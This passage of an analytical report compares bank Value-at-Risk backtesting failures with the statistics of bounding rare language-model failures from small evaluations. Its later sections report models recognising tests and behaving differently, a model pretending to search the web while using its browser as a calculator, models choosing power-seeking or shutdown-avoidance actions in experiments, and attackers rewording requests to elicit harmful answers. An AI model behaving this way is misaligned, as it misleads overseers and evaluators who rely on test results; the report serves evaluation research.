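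An exceedance is a day on which the loss is larger than the limit. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct 99% limit produces 2.5 exceedances on average. Supervisors compare this with the actual count in a backtest. Basel's rules put a bank with up to four exceedances in a green zone, one with five to nine in a yellow zone, and one with ten or more in a red zone. Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the green zone held roughly three times its ten-day VaR as capital. The multiplier rose in steps through the yellow zone and reached four in the red zone. If exceedances are independent, the chances of landing in each zone are:

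| True rate of exceedances | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as promised | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 4% | 3% | 43% | 54% |

A bank whose losses exceed the limit twice as often as promised therefore has a 44% chance of a clean report. Paul Kupiec's count test, published in 1995, has the same weakness. For x exceedances in n days and a promised rate p, it computes

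LR = −2 ln [ p^x · (1 − p)^(n−x) / ( (x/n)^x · (1 − x/n)^(n−x) ) ],

which compares how well the promised rate and the observed rate explain the record. A value above 3.84 rejects the promised rate at the 5% level. With 250 days and a promised rate of 1%, the test accepts anything from one to six exceedances, so observed rates from 0.4% to 2.4% all pass.

Neither check accounts for when the exceedances happen. A bank can usually absorb ten bad days spread over four years, but ten in one month could ruin it. In 1998 Peter Christoffersen added a test of independence, which compares how often an exceedance follows another exceedance with how often one follows an ordinary day. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) explains that the count and independence statistics can be added together to test both properties at once.

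The independence test compares only neighbouring days. Suppose a bank has 10 exceedances in 1,000 days, the promised 1%. The bank fails if they fall on ten consecutive days, which gives an independence statistic of about 90, but passes if they fall on every fourth day of a 40-day crisis, which gives 0.2. Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier later proposed a test that can detect such a pattern by using the time between exceedances. Tests of realised conformal coverage have a similar problem when misses have long memory.

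Berkowitz and O'Brien applied the count and independence tests to the actual limits of six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000, with one bank's record starting in 1997. This period included Russia's debt default in August 1998 and the market turmoil that lasted until October.

| Bank | Trading days | Exceedances | Of these, in August–October 1998 | p-value of the independence test |
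|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 569 | 3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 581 | 6 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 585 | 3 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 573 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 746 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 586 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 |

Of the banks' 16 exceedances, 14 came in those three months, when the rate was 3.6%, compared with 0.06% in the rest of the record. The total alone would suggest that the limits were too cautious, because correct limits would have produced about 36 exceedances. The independence test detected the clustering at only two banks. It missed bank 1, for example, where all three exceedances came in the same quarter but apparently not on neighbouring days.

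The losses beyond the limit were also large. During the turmoil, bank 6's limit averaged 1.4 standard deviations of its daily results, and one loss exceeded the limit by 15.4 standard deviations.

Part of the caution came from accounting, because the banks' daily results included fee income that their VaR models left out. Some banks also added up the limits of their trading desks as if all the desks would have their worst day together. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggests that supervisors' asymmetric penalties are another reason. Supervisors penalize a bank for having too many exceedances, so it has a motive to set its limit too high in ordinary times. This improves the overall count without improving the limit in a crisis.

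The same pattern returned in 2007. At four of O'Brien and Szerszen's five banks, the exceedance rate from the early 2000s through the financial crisis was not significantly different from 1%. But their tests rejected the independence of exceedances at every bank, because almost all of them fell in the crisis. From June 2007 the rates were between 2.7% and 4% at three banks, and 5% and 10% at the other two.

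### Why bad days come together

Cont (2001), in *Empirical properties of asset returns*, collected statistical properties that price changes share across many markets. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2025) tested whether Cont's 11 properties still hold in modern markets and found evidence for eight of them in Dow Jones index shares. Two of Cont's properties matter most for VaR.

Large price changes follow a power law, at least approximately. For daily changes in share indices, the tail index α is about 3, so the variance is finite and the tail is milder than those that make an average hard to bound. Even so, losses far beyond the VaR limit are much more likely than under a normal distribution. With α = 3, a loss of twice the 99% VaR is one-eighth as likely as a loss above the VaR, so it should occur about once in 800 trading days, or every three years. Under a normal distribution,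 it should occur about once in 600,000 trading days, or every 2,400 years.

Volatility, the typical size of price changes, also has a long memory. Today's price change is almost useless for predicting whether the price will rise or fall tomorrow, but a large change today makes a large change tomorrow more likely, in either direction. The correlation between the sizes of changes k days apart falls roughly as a power of k and persists for months. Estimates of the exponent usually lie between 0.2 and 0.4, which corresponds to a Hurst exponent H between 0.8 and 0.9. The 250 daily observations from a calm year therefore contain much less information about the next crisis than 250 independent observations would.

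These properties also undermine the common practice of turning a one-day limit into a ten-day limit by multiplying it by √10. Banks have often done this, but it is correct only if changes are independent and normally distributed, with constant volatility and an average of zero. *Converting 1-Day Volatility to h-Day Volatility* (Diebold, Hickman and colleagues, 1997) shows that the rule exaggerates how much long-term volatility fluctuates. Suppose daily volatility averages 1%, and the gap between its square and the average square shrinks by 5% a day. If volatility is 0.5% today, the rule predicts 7.9% over the next 250 days, when the correct figure is 15.3%. If volatility is 2% today, the rule predicts 31.6% instead of 17.6%. The rule therefore understates long-term risk when markets are calm, which is when banks and funds are most inclined to take more risk.

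### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that bet that small price differences between similar assets would disappear. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, reports that the fund began 1998 with $4.8 billion in capital and by the end of August held over $125 billion in assets, mostly bought with borrowed money. It lost $1.8 billion in August alone. In September, 14 financial firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent a default, in return for a 90% stake in the fund.

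LTCM had given investors a daily standard deviation of $45 million and a monthly one of $206 million, which is the daily figure multiplied by √21 for the 21 trading days in a month. The August loss was almost nine monthly standard deviations, which a normal distribution would produce about once in 10^18 months. According to *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000), the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on short-term history and concentrated its positions.

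But the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed LTCM's partners for *Arbitrage*, found that they had deliberately added safety margins to their model. The correlations between their positions had been 0.1 or less over five years, but they used about 0.3 in their risk analyses. The model predicted an annual volatility of 14.5%, while the actual figure before the crisis was 11%.

The safety margin on correlations was too small for the losses that followed Russia's default. Suppose a fund has 100 positions, each with a standard deviation of $1 million. The total has a standard deviation of $33 million if the correlation between any two positions is 0.1, $55 million if it is 0.3, and $84 million if it is 0.7. After the default, investors everywhere sold risky assets and bought safe ones, and positions that had seemed unrelated lost money together. The President's Working Group adds that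 the models also assumed LTCM could sell quickly without moving prices, even though its positions were among the largest in some markets.

According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, at least two partners described the loss as a "10 sigma" (ten standard deviation) event, and therefore as bad luck. The book argues that such an event is evidence against the model under which it is nearly impossible. Suppose someone initially believes that a normal distribution is a billion times more likely than a power law under which such losses occur once in 10,000 days. After a single 10-sigma loss, they should believe that the power law is more than ten billion times more likely than the normal distribution.

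### Goldman Sachs and UBS, 2007 and 2008

In August 2007, with one of its hedge funds down 27% since the start of the year, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Press reports said this should happen once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated that under a normal distribution, a single loss of this size should occur once in about 10^135 years. Even the expected wait for an eight-standard-deviation loss would be far longer than the age of the universe.

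Dowd and colleagues dismiss the defence that real losses have heavier tails, because they think a 25-sigma loss would still have a negligible probability. This is true of some heavier tails but not of a power law like the one in share prices. For a Student's t distribution with α = 3, a 25-sigma loss occurs about once in 74,000 trading days, or every 300 years. Heavy tails can therefore explain one such day but not several in a row, because two consecutive independent losses of this size would take over 20 million years on average. The most likely explanation is that volatility had risen and the bank was still measuring losses against a standard deviation from calmer times.

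The Swiss bank UBS exceeded its 99% limit 16 times in the third quarter of 2007, according to a trade-press report from late that year, *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. These were its first exceedances since 1998, so it had gone at least eight and a half years, or about 2,125 trading days, without one. If those days had been independent and equally likely to produce an exceedance, the rule of three would have put the exceedance rate below about 0.14% with 95% confidence, but the rate that quarter was about 25%.

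UBS's 2,125 days without an exceedance should have been a warning, because a correct 99% limit would produce such a run less than once in a billion tries. The limit was far too high for the calm years and then far too low for the crisis. According to its *Registration Document* (2009), UBS had 29 exceedances in 2007 and 50 in 2008, when they occurred on about one trading day in five. The 2008 count was high even though UBS had removed its illiquid American mortgage positions from the calculation at the start of that year.

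UBS based its limit on the previous five years and acknowledged that this made it slow to react. The delay occurs because, under historical simulation, if volatility suddenly rises and every new bad loss is larger than any in the window, about a dozen such losses must occur before the limit reaches their level. A plain five-year window lacks the correction used in adaptive conformal inference, which lowers its target miss rate after every miss.

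In March 2020 the problem recurred across whole markets. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal distribution to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022 and finds a standard deviation of 1.187%. On 16 March 2020, five days after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, the index fell 12.9%, or about 11 standard deviations. Under the fitted distribution, the probability of such a fall on any given day is less than 1 in 10^27, even though the data used for the fit include that day.

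### Modelling the tail and the volatility

Historical simulation can't predict a loss larger than any its positions would have suffered in the window. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. The usual method, peaks over threshold, uses only the losses above some high threshold u. For most common distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If a fraction q of all losses exceed u, then

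P(X > u + y) ≈ q · (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. For a power law, ξ equals 1/α. The analyst estimates both numbers from the losses above u and uses the formula to calculate VaR at any level. Researchers have since tried related extrapolations on failures of language models.

Suppose that in 1,000 days, 50 losses exceed 2% of a portfolio's value, and the best estimates are β = 0.67% and ξ = 1/3. With so few large losses, the 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0 to 0.7, even if the losses are independent. The table shows how the limits change with ξ when β is fixed. The last column is the average loss on the worst 0.1% of days.

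| ξ | 99% VaR | 99.9% VaR | Average loss beyond the 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 1/3 | 3.4% | 7.4% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 4.0% | 16% | 50% |

Four years of daily data therefore determine the 99% limit fairly well, but say little about losses ten times as rare.

Jondeau and Rockinger (2003) warn that tail-index estimates are likely to be severely biased when returns are not independent. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns*, which examines 100 years of daily Dow Jones returns, finds that even the generalised Pareto method lacks power under strong dependence.

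Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey addressed this problem in 2000 by removing most of the dependence before estimating the tail. They used a GARCH model, which updates its forecast of volatility every day:

tomorrow's variance = ω + θ · (today's surprise)² + φ · (today's variance),

where the surprise is the difference between today's return and its forecast, and ω, θ and φ are constants estimated from the record. Their method has four steps:

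1. Fit the GARCH model to past returns.
2. Divide each day's surprise by the volatility that the model had forecast for that day. The results should be nearly independent, because a 4% loss in a turbulent week and a 1% loss in a calm one may now count the same.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest of these scaled losses.
4. Multiply the resulting tail limit by tomorrow's forecast volatility and adjust for the expected return.

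Even simpler GARCH models can compete with the banks' own models. Berkowitz and O'Brien fitted one, with normally distributed surprises, to each bank's past trading results alone, without information about current positions. Losses still exceeded its limits on only about 1% of days, with lower average limits than the banks' own at five of the six banks. In the turmoil of 1998, its limits rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceedances, while the banks' own limits changed between −20% and +30%.

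O'Brien and Szerszen found that losses during the 2007 crisis exceeded GARCH-based limits too often, but found no clustering of these exceedances. The limits also changed too much after a single large loss. Standard GARCH models have short memory because the influence of a shock fades geometrically, so they don't capture the slower decline in measured volatility correlations.

### Expected shortfall and stress tests

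A better VaR still doesn't limit the size of the losses beyond it. Expected shortfall takes those losses into account by averaging the losses in a set fraction of the worst cases. The Basel Committee's revised rules for trading risk, completed in 2019, replace the 99% VaR with a 97.5% expected shortfall, which averages the worst 2.5% of cases, when banks use their own models to set capital. The rules also calibrate the calculation to a past period of stress. Switzerland applied them in January 2025, while the European Commission postponed their start in the European Union to January 2027.

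For a normal distribution, expected shortfall is almost the same as the 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations compared with 2.33). For a power law, it is about 10% higher than the 99% VaR with α = 3 and 63% higher with α = 1.5. Expected shortfall therefore responds to a heavy tail, but only if the estimate of the tail is right. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it by McNeil and Frey's method. Before the crisis, their estimates were reasonably close to the actual average loss beyond the limit, but during the crisis they were too low. They note that expected shortfall needs more data than VaR for the same accuracy. It is also harder to check, because a backtest must assess the size of a few extreme losses instead of counting them. The revised rules still use VaR exceedances for backtesting. *UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4* reports that the bank's fourth exceedance of 2021 left it one short of the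 number that raises its capital multiplier under Swiss rules.

After 2008, UBS put less emphasis on VaR and more on stress tests. A stress test supposes a specific disaster, such as a large shock in one market that spreads to others, and calculates what the bank would lose. It needs no assumption about tails or independence, but it gives no probability, so it isn't a confidence bound. Its value depends on whether someone has thought of the right disaster. LTCM had run stress tests for a stock-market crash, an Italian default, a Chinese devaluation and the failure of European monetary union. UBS warns that actual market moves may be worse than its scenarios.

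### When many banks use the same limit

A limit can also change the risk it is used to measure. The economist Jón Daníelsson and colleagues argued that shared risk models can make losses move together. Suppose many banks hold similar assets, use similar models and are close to their limits. If volatility doubles, each bank's VaR doubles, and each must sell about half its positions to get back under the limit. The sales push prices down, which raises volatility further and forces more sales. Each bank's model takes prices as given, even though the trades that banks make in response to their models help set those prices.

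LTCM's collapse shows that similar positions can have this effect even without a common limit. MacKenzie describes how other funds and banks copied LTCM's trades until they held a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions. When some of them sold, they moved prices against the rest, who then had to sell too. The past correlations of 0.1 came mostly from a period when fewer firms held these trades.

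The evidence that VaR limits themselves cause such spirals is weaker. In Berkowitz and O'Brien's data, the correlations between banks' limits were negative as often as positive, even in the turmoil of 1998. Banks' limits did rise together in the 2007 crisis, but O'Brien and Szerszen found that the rise took months. They doubt that such slow changes could produce the strong feedback the theory predicts.

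The slowness that caused so many exceedances may thus have protected the market from forced sales. GARCH-based limits react within days. If every bank adopted them, each limit would be more accurate, but the feedback could become stronger. In a paper on whether capital charges destabilised markets in 1998, Jorion criticises the literature for concentrating on accurate one-day forecasts, when fluctuations in the capital requirement also matter. The European Central Bank faced this trade-off in April 2020, when it temporarily reduced part of the capital multiplier to offset increases that exceedances during the pandemic turmoil could trigger.

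### Ordinary days and the comparison with AI

Defenders of VaR say it was meant for ordinary days, and on those days it works reasonably well. Before the 2007 crisis, higher bank limits tended to precede larger gains and losses. Tran, Gilder and Joseph, in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, studied seven banks from 2001 to 2014 and found that historical simulation and GARCH models with normally distributed shocks gave more accurate limits than the banks' own models in normal markets. In the crisis, GARCH models with heavier tails did better. A daily limit can help a bank notice that a trader has doubled a position, whatever the shape of the tail. The defence is weaker when VaR also determines capital, because a bank needs capital most when markets are not ordinary.

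Developers of AI systems can learn from these failures, but they lack much of what allowed banks to discover them. A bank knows its profit or loss every evening, in one currency, and has years of these results. An AI developer may not notice a failure, and has no agreed unit for adding up harms as different as a leaked record, an hour of outage and a piece of dangerous advice. A bank can also calculate how today's positions would have performed on any past day, because its own trades usually have little effect on prices. A developer can rerun old prompts on a new model, but in a longer interaction the user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so the old log doesn't show what would have happened with the new model.

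Even banks can backtest only their least demanding limits. Losses should exceed a one-day 99% VaR about 2.5 times a year, often enough to expose a very bad model fairly soon. For the risk of insolvency, UBS used a confidence level above 99.9% over one year. At 99.9%, it would take about 2,500 years to observe 2.5 such losses. A claim that an AI system will cause a catastrophe less than once in 1,000 years is equally hard to backtest.

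## Can a small evaluation of a language model bound failures at deployment scale?

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions of messages a day. By the rule of three, 3,000 test runs without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. At a billion messages a day, a rate just under that limit means nearly a million failures a day. The developer would need about three billion runs without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the model fails less than once a day on average.

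*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of a rarer failure, in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion user prompts would contain about a hundred. The rule of three still holds, because a million clean runs allow up to 30,000 failures in ten billion, but the test can't distinguish this model from one that never fails.

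### Related questions and short tests

Even at the scale of the test, the usual margins of error are often too small. Many test sets contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a correction from the social sciences. For n questions with scores sᵢ and average s̄,

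(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If related questions tend to succeed or fail together, most of these products are positive and the error grows. Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. The last column converts the ratio into an effective sample size.

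| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

On DROP, a nominal 95% interval that ignored the groups would contain the true score only about 48% of the time.

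The correction doesn't help when a test records no failures, because both standard errors are then zero. The tester has to use the rule of three instead and decide what counts as a trial. For a safety test built like DROP, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.03% if all 9,622 questions were independent, and 0.5% if all the questions about a passage always failed together.

Confidence intervals from short tests can also be too narrow even when the questions aren't grouped. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and checked the textbook interval, which uses the central limit theorem (CLT) to treat the average as normally distributed. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interval performs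 much worse when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and the interval then shrinks to the single value zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. For 100 answers with no failures, these give upper limits of about 3.7% and 3.6%, close to the 3% given by the rule of three. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage in their small tests. But a record with no failures gives little evidence about how failures cluster, so the Bayesian model's result then depends heavily on the tester's prior assumptions.

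Official guidance has begun to address these problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes explicit statistical models of test results that also estimate each question's difficulty. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the publication separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. If the test questions are a sample, the interval for accuracy across the population has to be wider. But that population may differ from the messages users send.

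### Forecasting the riskiest prompt from near misses

A prompt that passes a test may still have come close to failing. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that the test did not contain:

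1. For each test prompt, estimate its elicitation probability p, the chance that one output shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p into the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

This is a form of peaks over threshold in which the tail of the scores is always exponential (ξ = 0). Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the fitted line passes through p = 0.0001% for the riskiest prompt in 100 and p = 0.01% for the riskiest in 1,000. The second probability is 10^(−4) and the first 10^(−6), so a tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. The line assumes that this continues:

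| Riskiest prompt in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (within the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the test. If the second probability were 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the last forecast would fall from 6.5% to 1.2%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, with prompts that sought dangerous information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the sampled prompts. The forecast would therefore have held as an upper limit about two times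 in three, far less often than a 95% confidence bound should.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The errors were much smaller in a second set of experiments, which gave a model different instructions and measured how likely it was to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

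For most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples per prompt. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all outputs, which can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause one. For example, 100,000 prompts that each fail once in 10,000 tries will produce about ten failures.

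### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They trace the error partly to noise in the few highest test scores, which usually makes the forecast too high because the standard formula for their rarity makes the line too steep. This may explain why fewer than half of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. The other causes depend on the model and can outweigh the noise. If the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, the true curve rises above the line. If deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, the line describes only the common kinds.

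In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecaster can predict the scores of rare prompts if common prompts carry little information about them. Bahadur and Savage's theorem about means rests on the same difficulty.

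Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that a line through the test scores predicts the highest scores in a larger set. They add safeguards to keep the training from improving the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The method has so far been tried only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and training needs large sets of scored prompts. It may also teach a model to lower its scores without becoming safer, so they advise checking the result with measurements that the training didn't use.

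### Sampling from an unsafe copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate elicitation probabilities with less computation. They first show that one output per prompt is not enough. They sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to evade the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Across the five models, that share ranged from 18% to 99.5%.

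A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing in 500 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from an unsafe copy of the model, which they make by shifting its internal activations towards harmful answers. They correct for this with importance sampling, the same reweighting that lets an operator judge a new policy from old logs. If the copy gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

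The method requires access to the model's weights and a second model that reliably detects harmful answers. The unsafe copy must also produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the original sometimes gives a harmful answer that the copy almost never gives, most sets of samples from the copy will omit it, and the estimate will usually be too low. When that answer does appear, it will receive a very large weight. The estimate is correct on average, but it can have the same heavy tail as other importance-weighted averages, and it isn't an upper confidence bound.

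Angell and colleagues also did not check their estimates for very rare failures against direct counts. They compared the two kinds of estimate only for requests where ordinary sampling had found some harm, which in 10,000 samples means a probability of very roughly one in 10,000 or more. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion.

They also used the estimates to forecast the worst probability among unseen prompts, with good results. But the prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random into a test set and a deployment set. Nearly every request therefore had versions in both sets, which makes the task easier than forecasting the response to new requests.

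### A bound on the time to the first unsafe output

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives each new prompt a lower limit on the number of outputs it can produce before the first unsafe one. A limit of 200, for instance, suggests that a user could regenerate the answer 199 times before an unsafe output appears. With a 90% target, the limit should hold for 90% of prompts.

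The method adapts conformal prediction to records that end early. Medical researchers face this problem when a trial finishes while some patients are still alive, since they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Here, the tester stops sampling a prompt when its budget runs out:

1. Train a model to predict the time to the first unsafe output from the prompt.
2. For each calibration prompt, decide at random, with a known probability, whether to sample it up to its predicted limit or not at all.
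3. Give each sampled prompt a weight of 1 divided by that probability, so that it also represents similar prompts that the tester skipped.
4. Choose the highest limits for which the weighted share of prompts that fail too early is at most 10%.

The guarantee allows any dependence between the outputs for one prompt, so it covers a conversation in which an attacker learns from each reply. But it requires the prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution as future prompts. The tester must also set the sampling budget for each prompt before seeing its outputs.

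With probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage falls short of the target by no more than

√( (2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. Suppose n is 20,000 and δ is 5%. If the tester can sample every prompt up to its limit, γ is 1 and the guaranteed coverage is 86.8%. If the limits go up to 2,000 outputs but the budget averages 200 per prompt, γ can be as high as 10, and the guarantee falls to about 72%. The method did better than this in practice. In an experiment with nearly 100,000 prompts and a small Llama model, coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget tested.

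With 90% coverage, one prompt in ten can still fail before its limit. The guarantee is also an average over all prompts, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for prompts selected for their especially high limits. An operator who relaxed the safety checks on the prompts with the highest limits would be selecting prompts this way. The limits can help set usage caps and find prompts that need closer checks, but they don't bound the number of failures across a deployment.

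### Attackers and changing users

Jones, Angell, Davidov and their colleagues all assume that test prompts represent later ones. An attacker deliberately violates this assumption. A request with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer will rarely do so for an ordinary user, but someone who repeats it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

Rewording a harmful request can succeed in far fewer attempts than repeating it. In one of Angell and colleagues' examples, a harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated success probability of about one in 8 million. Another model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings without trying to defeat any safeguard, and the most effective one raised the probability to 28%. An attacker who found that wording would need fewer than four attempts on average. Testing each request in only one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from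 someone who can try many.

Usage also changes without any attacker, as new features attract new kinds of requests. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when the test and deployment distributions are almost identical by standard measures, their worst scores can differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough, because the small difference may lie entirely among the rare prompts that produce those scores. In their password game, drawing test prompts only from the mildest type of attack raised the squared forecast error from about 3 to 14.

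### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

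A model that recognises a test may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models complied with harmful requests at noticeably different rates when they believed nobody was observing them, and another in which models' stated suspicions of a test had little effect. However, researchers at OpenAI report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

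If recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, a larger test may add almost no information. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test and fails 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, only 30 of 3,000 test runs are informative. The test then has a 74% chance of showing no failures, in which case the developer reports a failure rate below 0.1% when the rate in use is close to 1%.

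### Replaying real traffic and releasing in stages

Jones and colleagues reply that developers can draw test prompts from past use or a small beta test, and can update the forecast during deployment. OpenAI tried a version of this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took de-identified ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last reply with one from a new model. The share of new replies that are bad is the forecast of how often the new model will reply badly, and the company can check that forecast after release.

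Replaying real conversations largely removes the signs of a test. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both the real and the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conversations from conventional evaluations. The forecasts were also fairly accurate, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In the 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models, replaying predicted the direction of the change in 12, and a standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same.

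In one forecast, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because even 2 cases in 100,000 independent replies would give a 95% upper limit of 6.3 per 100,000. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and the real software environment, which a confidence interval based on the replayed conversations would not account for.

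The conversations also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may account for some of this. They suggest replaying the most recent traffic, which helps with drift but leaves less data for measuring rare failures. In OpenAI's experiments, replaying couldn't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce 5,000 cases a day if the model handled a billion messages daily.

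Developers can learn about rarer failures by releasing a model in stages. Suppose each stage has ten times as many runs as the last. If a stage of n runs has no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate, so the developer should expect at most 30 failures in the next stage. This number is the same whether n is a thousand or a billion. Staged release can therefore keep the number of unexpected failures small when each failure is tolerable and the developer can stop in time.

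The arithmetic is much less favourable if a single failure would be a catastrophe. Suppose a developer expands deployment in stages and wants the chance of a clean record followed by a failure in the next stage to stay below 5%, whatever the true failure rate. Each stage can then be only about one seventh as large as the whole record before it. Growing from 3,000 runs to three billion would take more than 100 stages, each with a chance of error of up to 5%. These figures assume that failures are independent, that the developer notices every one, and that new users behave like the earlier ones.

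## Do failures of AI systems in use have heavy tails and arrive together?

Failures of AI systems do arrive together. Fleets of driverless taxis have repeatedly stopped in large groups because of a shared cause. There is much weaker evidence that losses from AI failures are heavy-tailed, and no known study has tested such failures for long memory. In the table below, "measured" means that someone has collected data on the property, "plausible" means that a known mechanism could produce it, and "assumed" means that modellers have borrowed it from other fields.

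| Property | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
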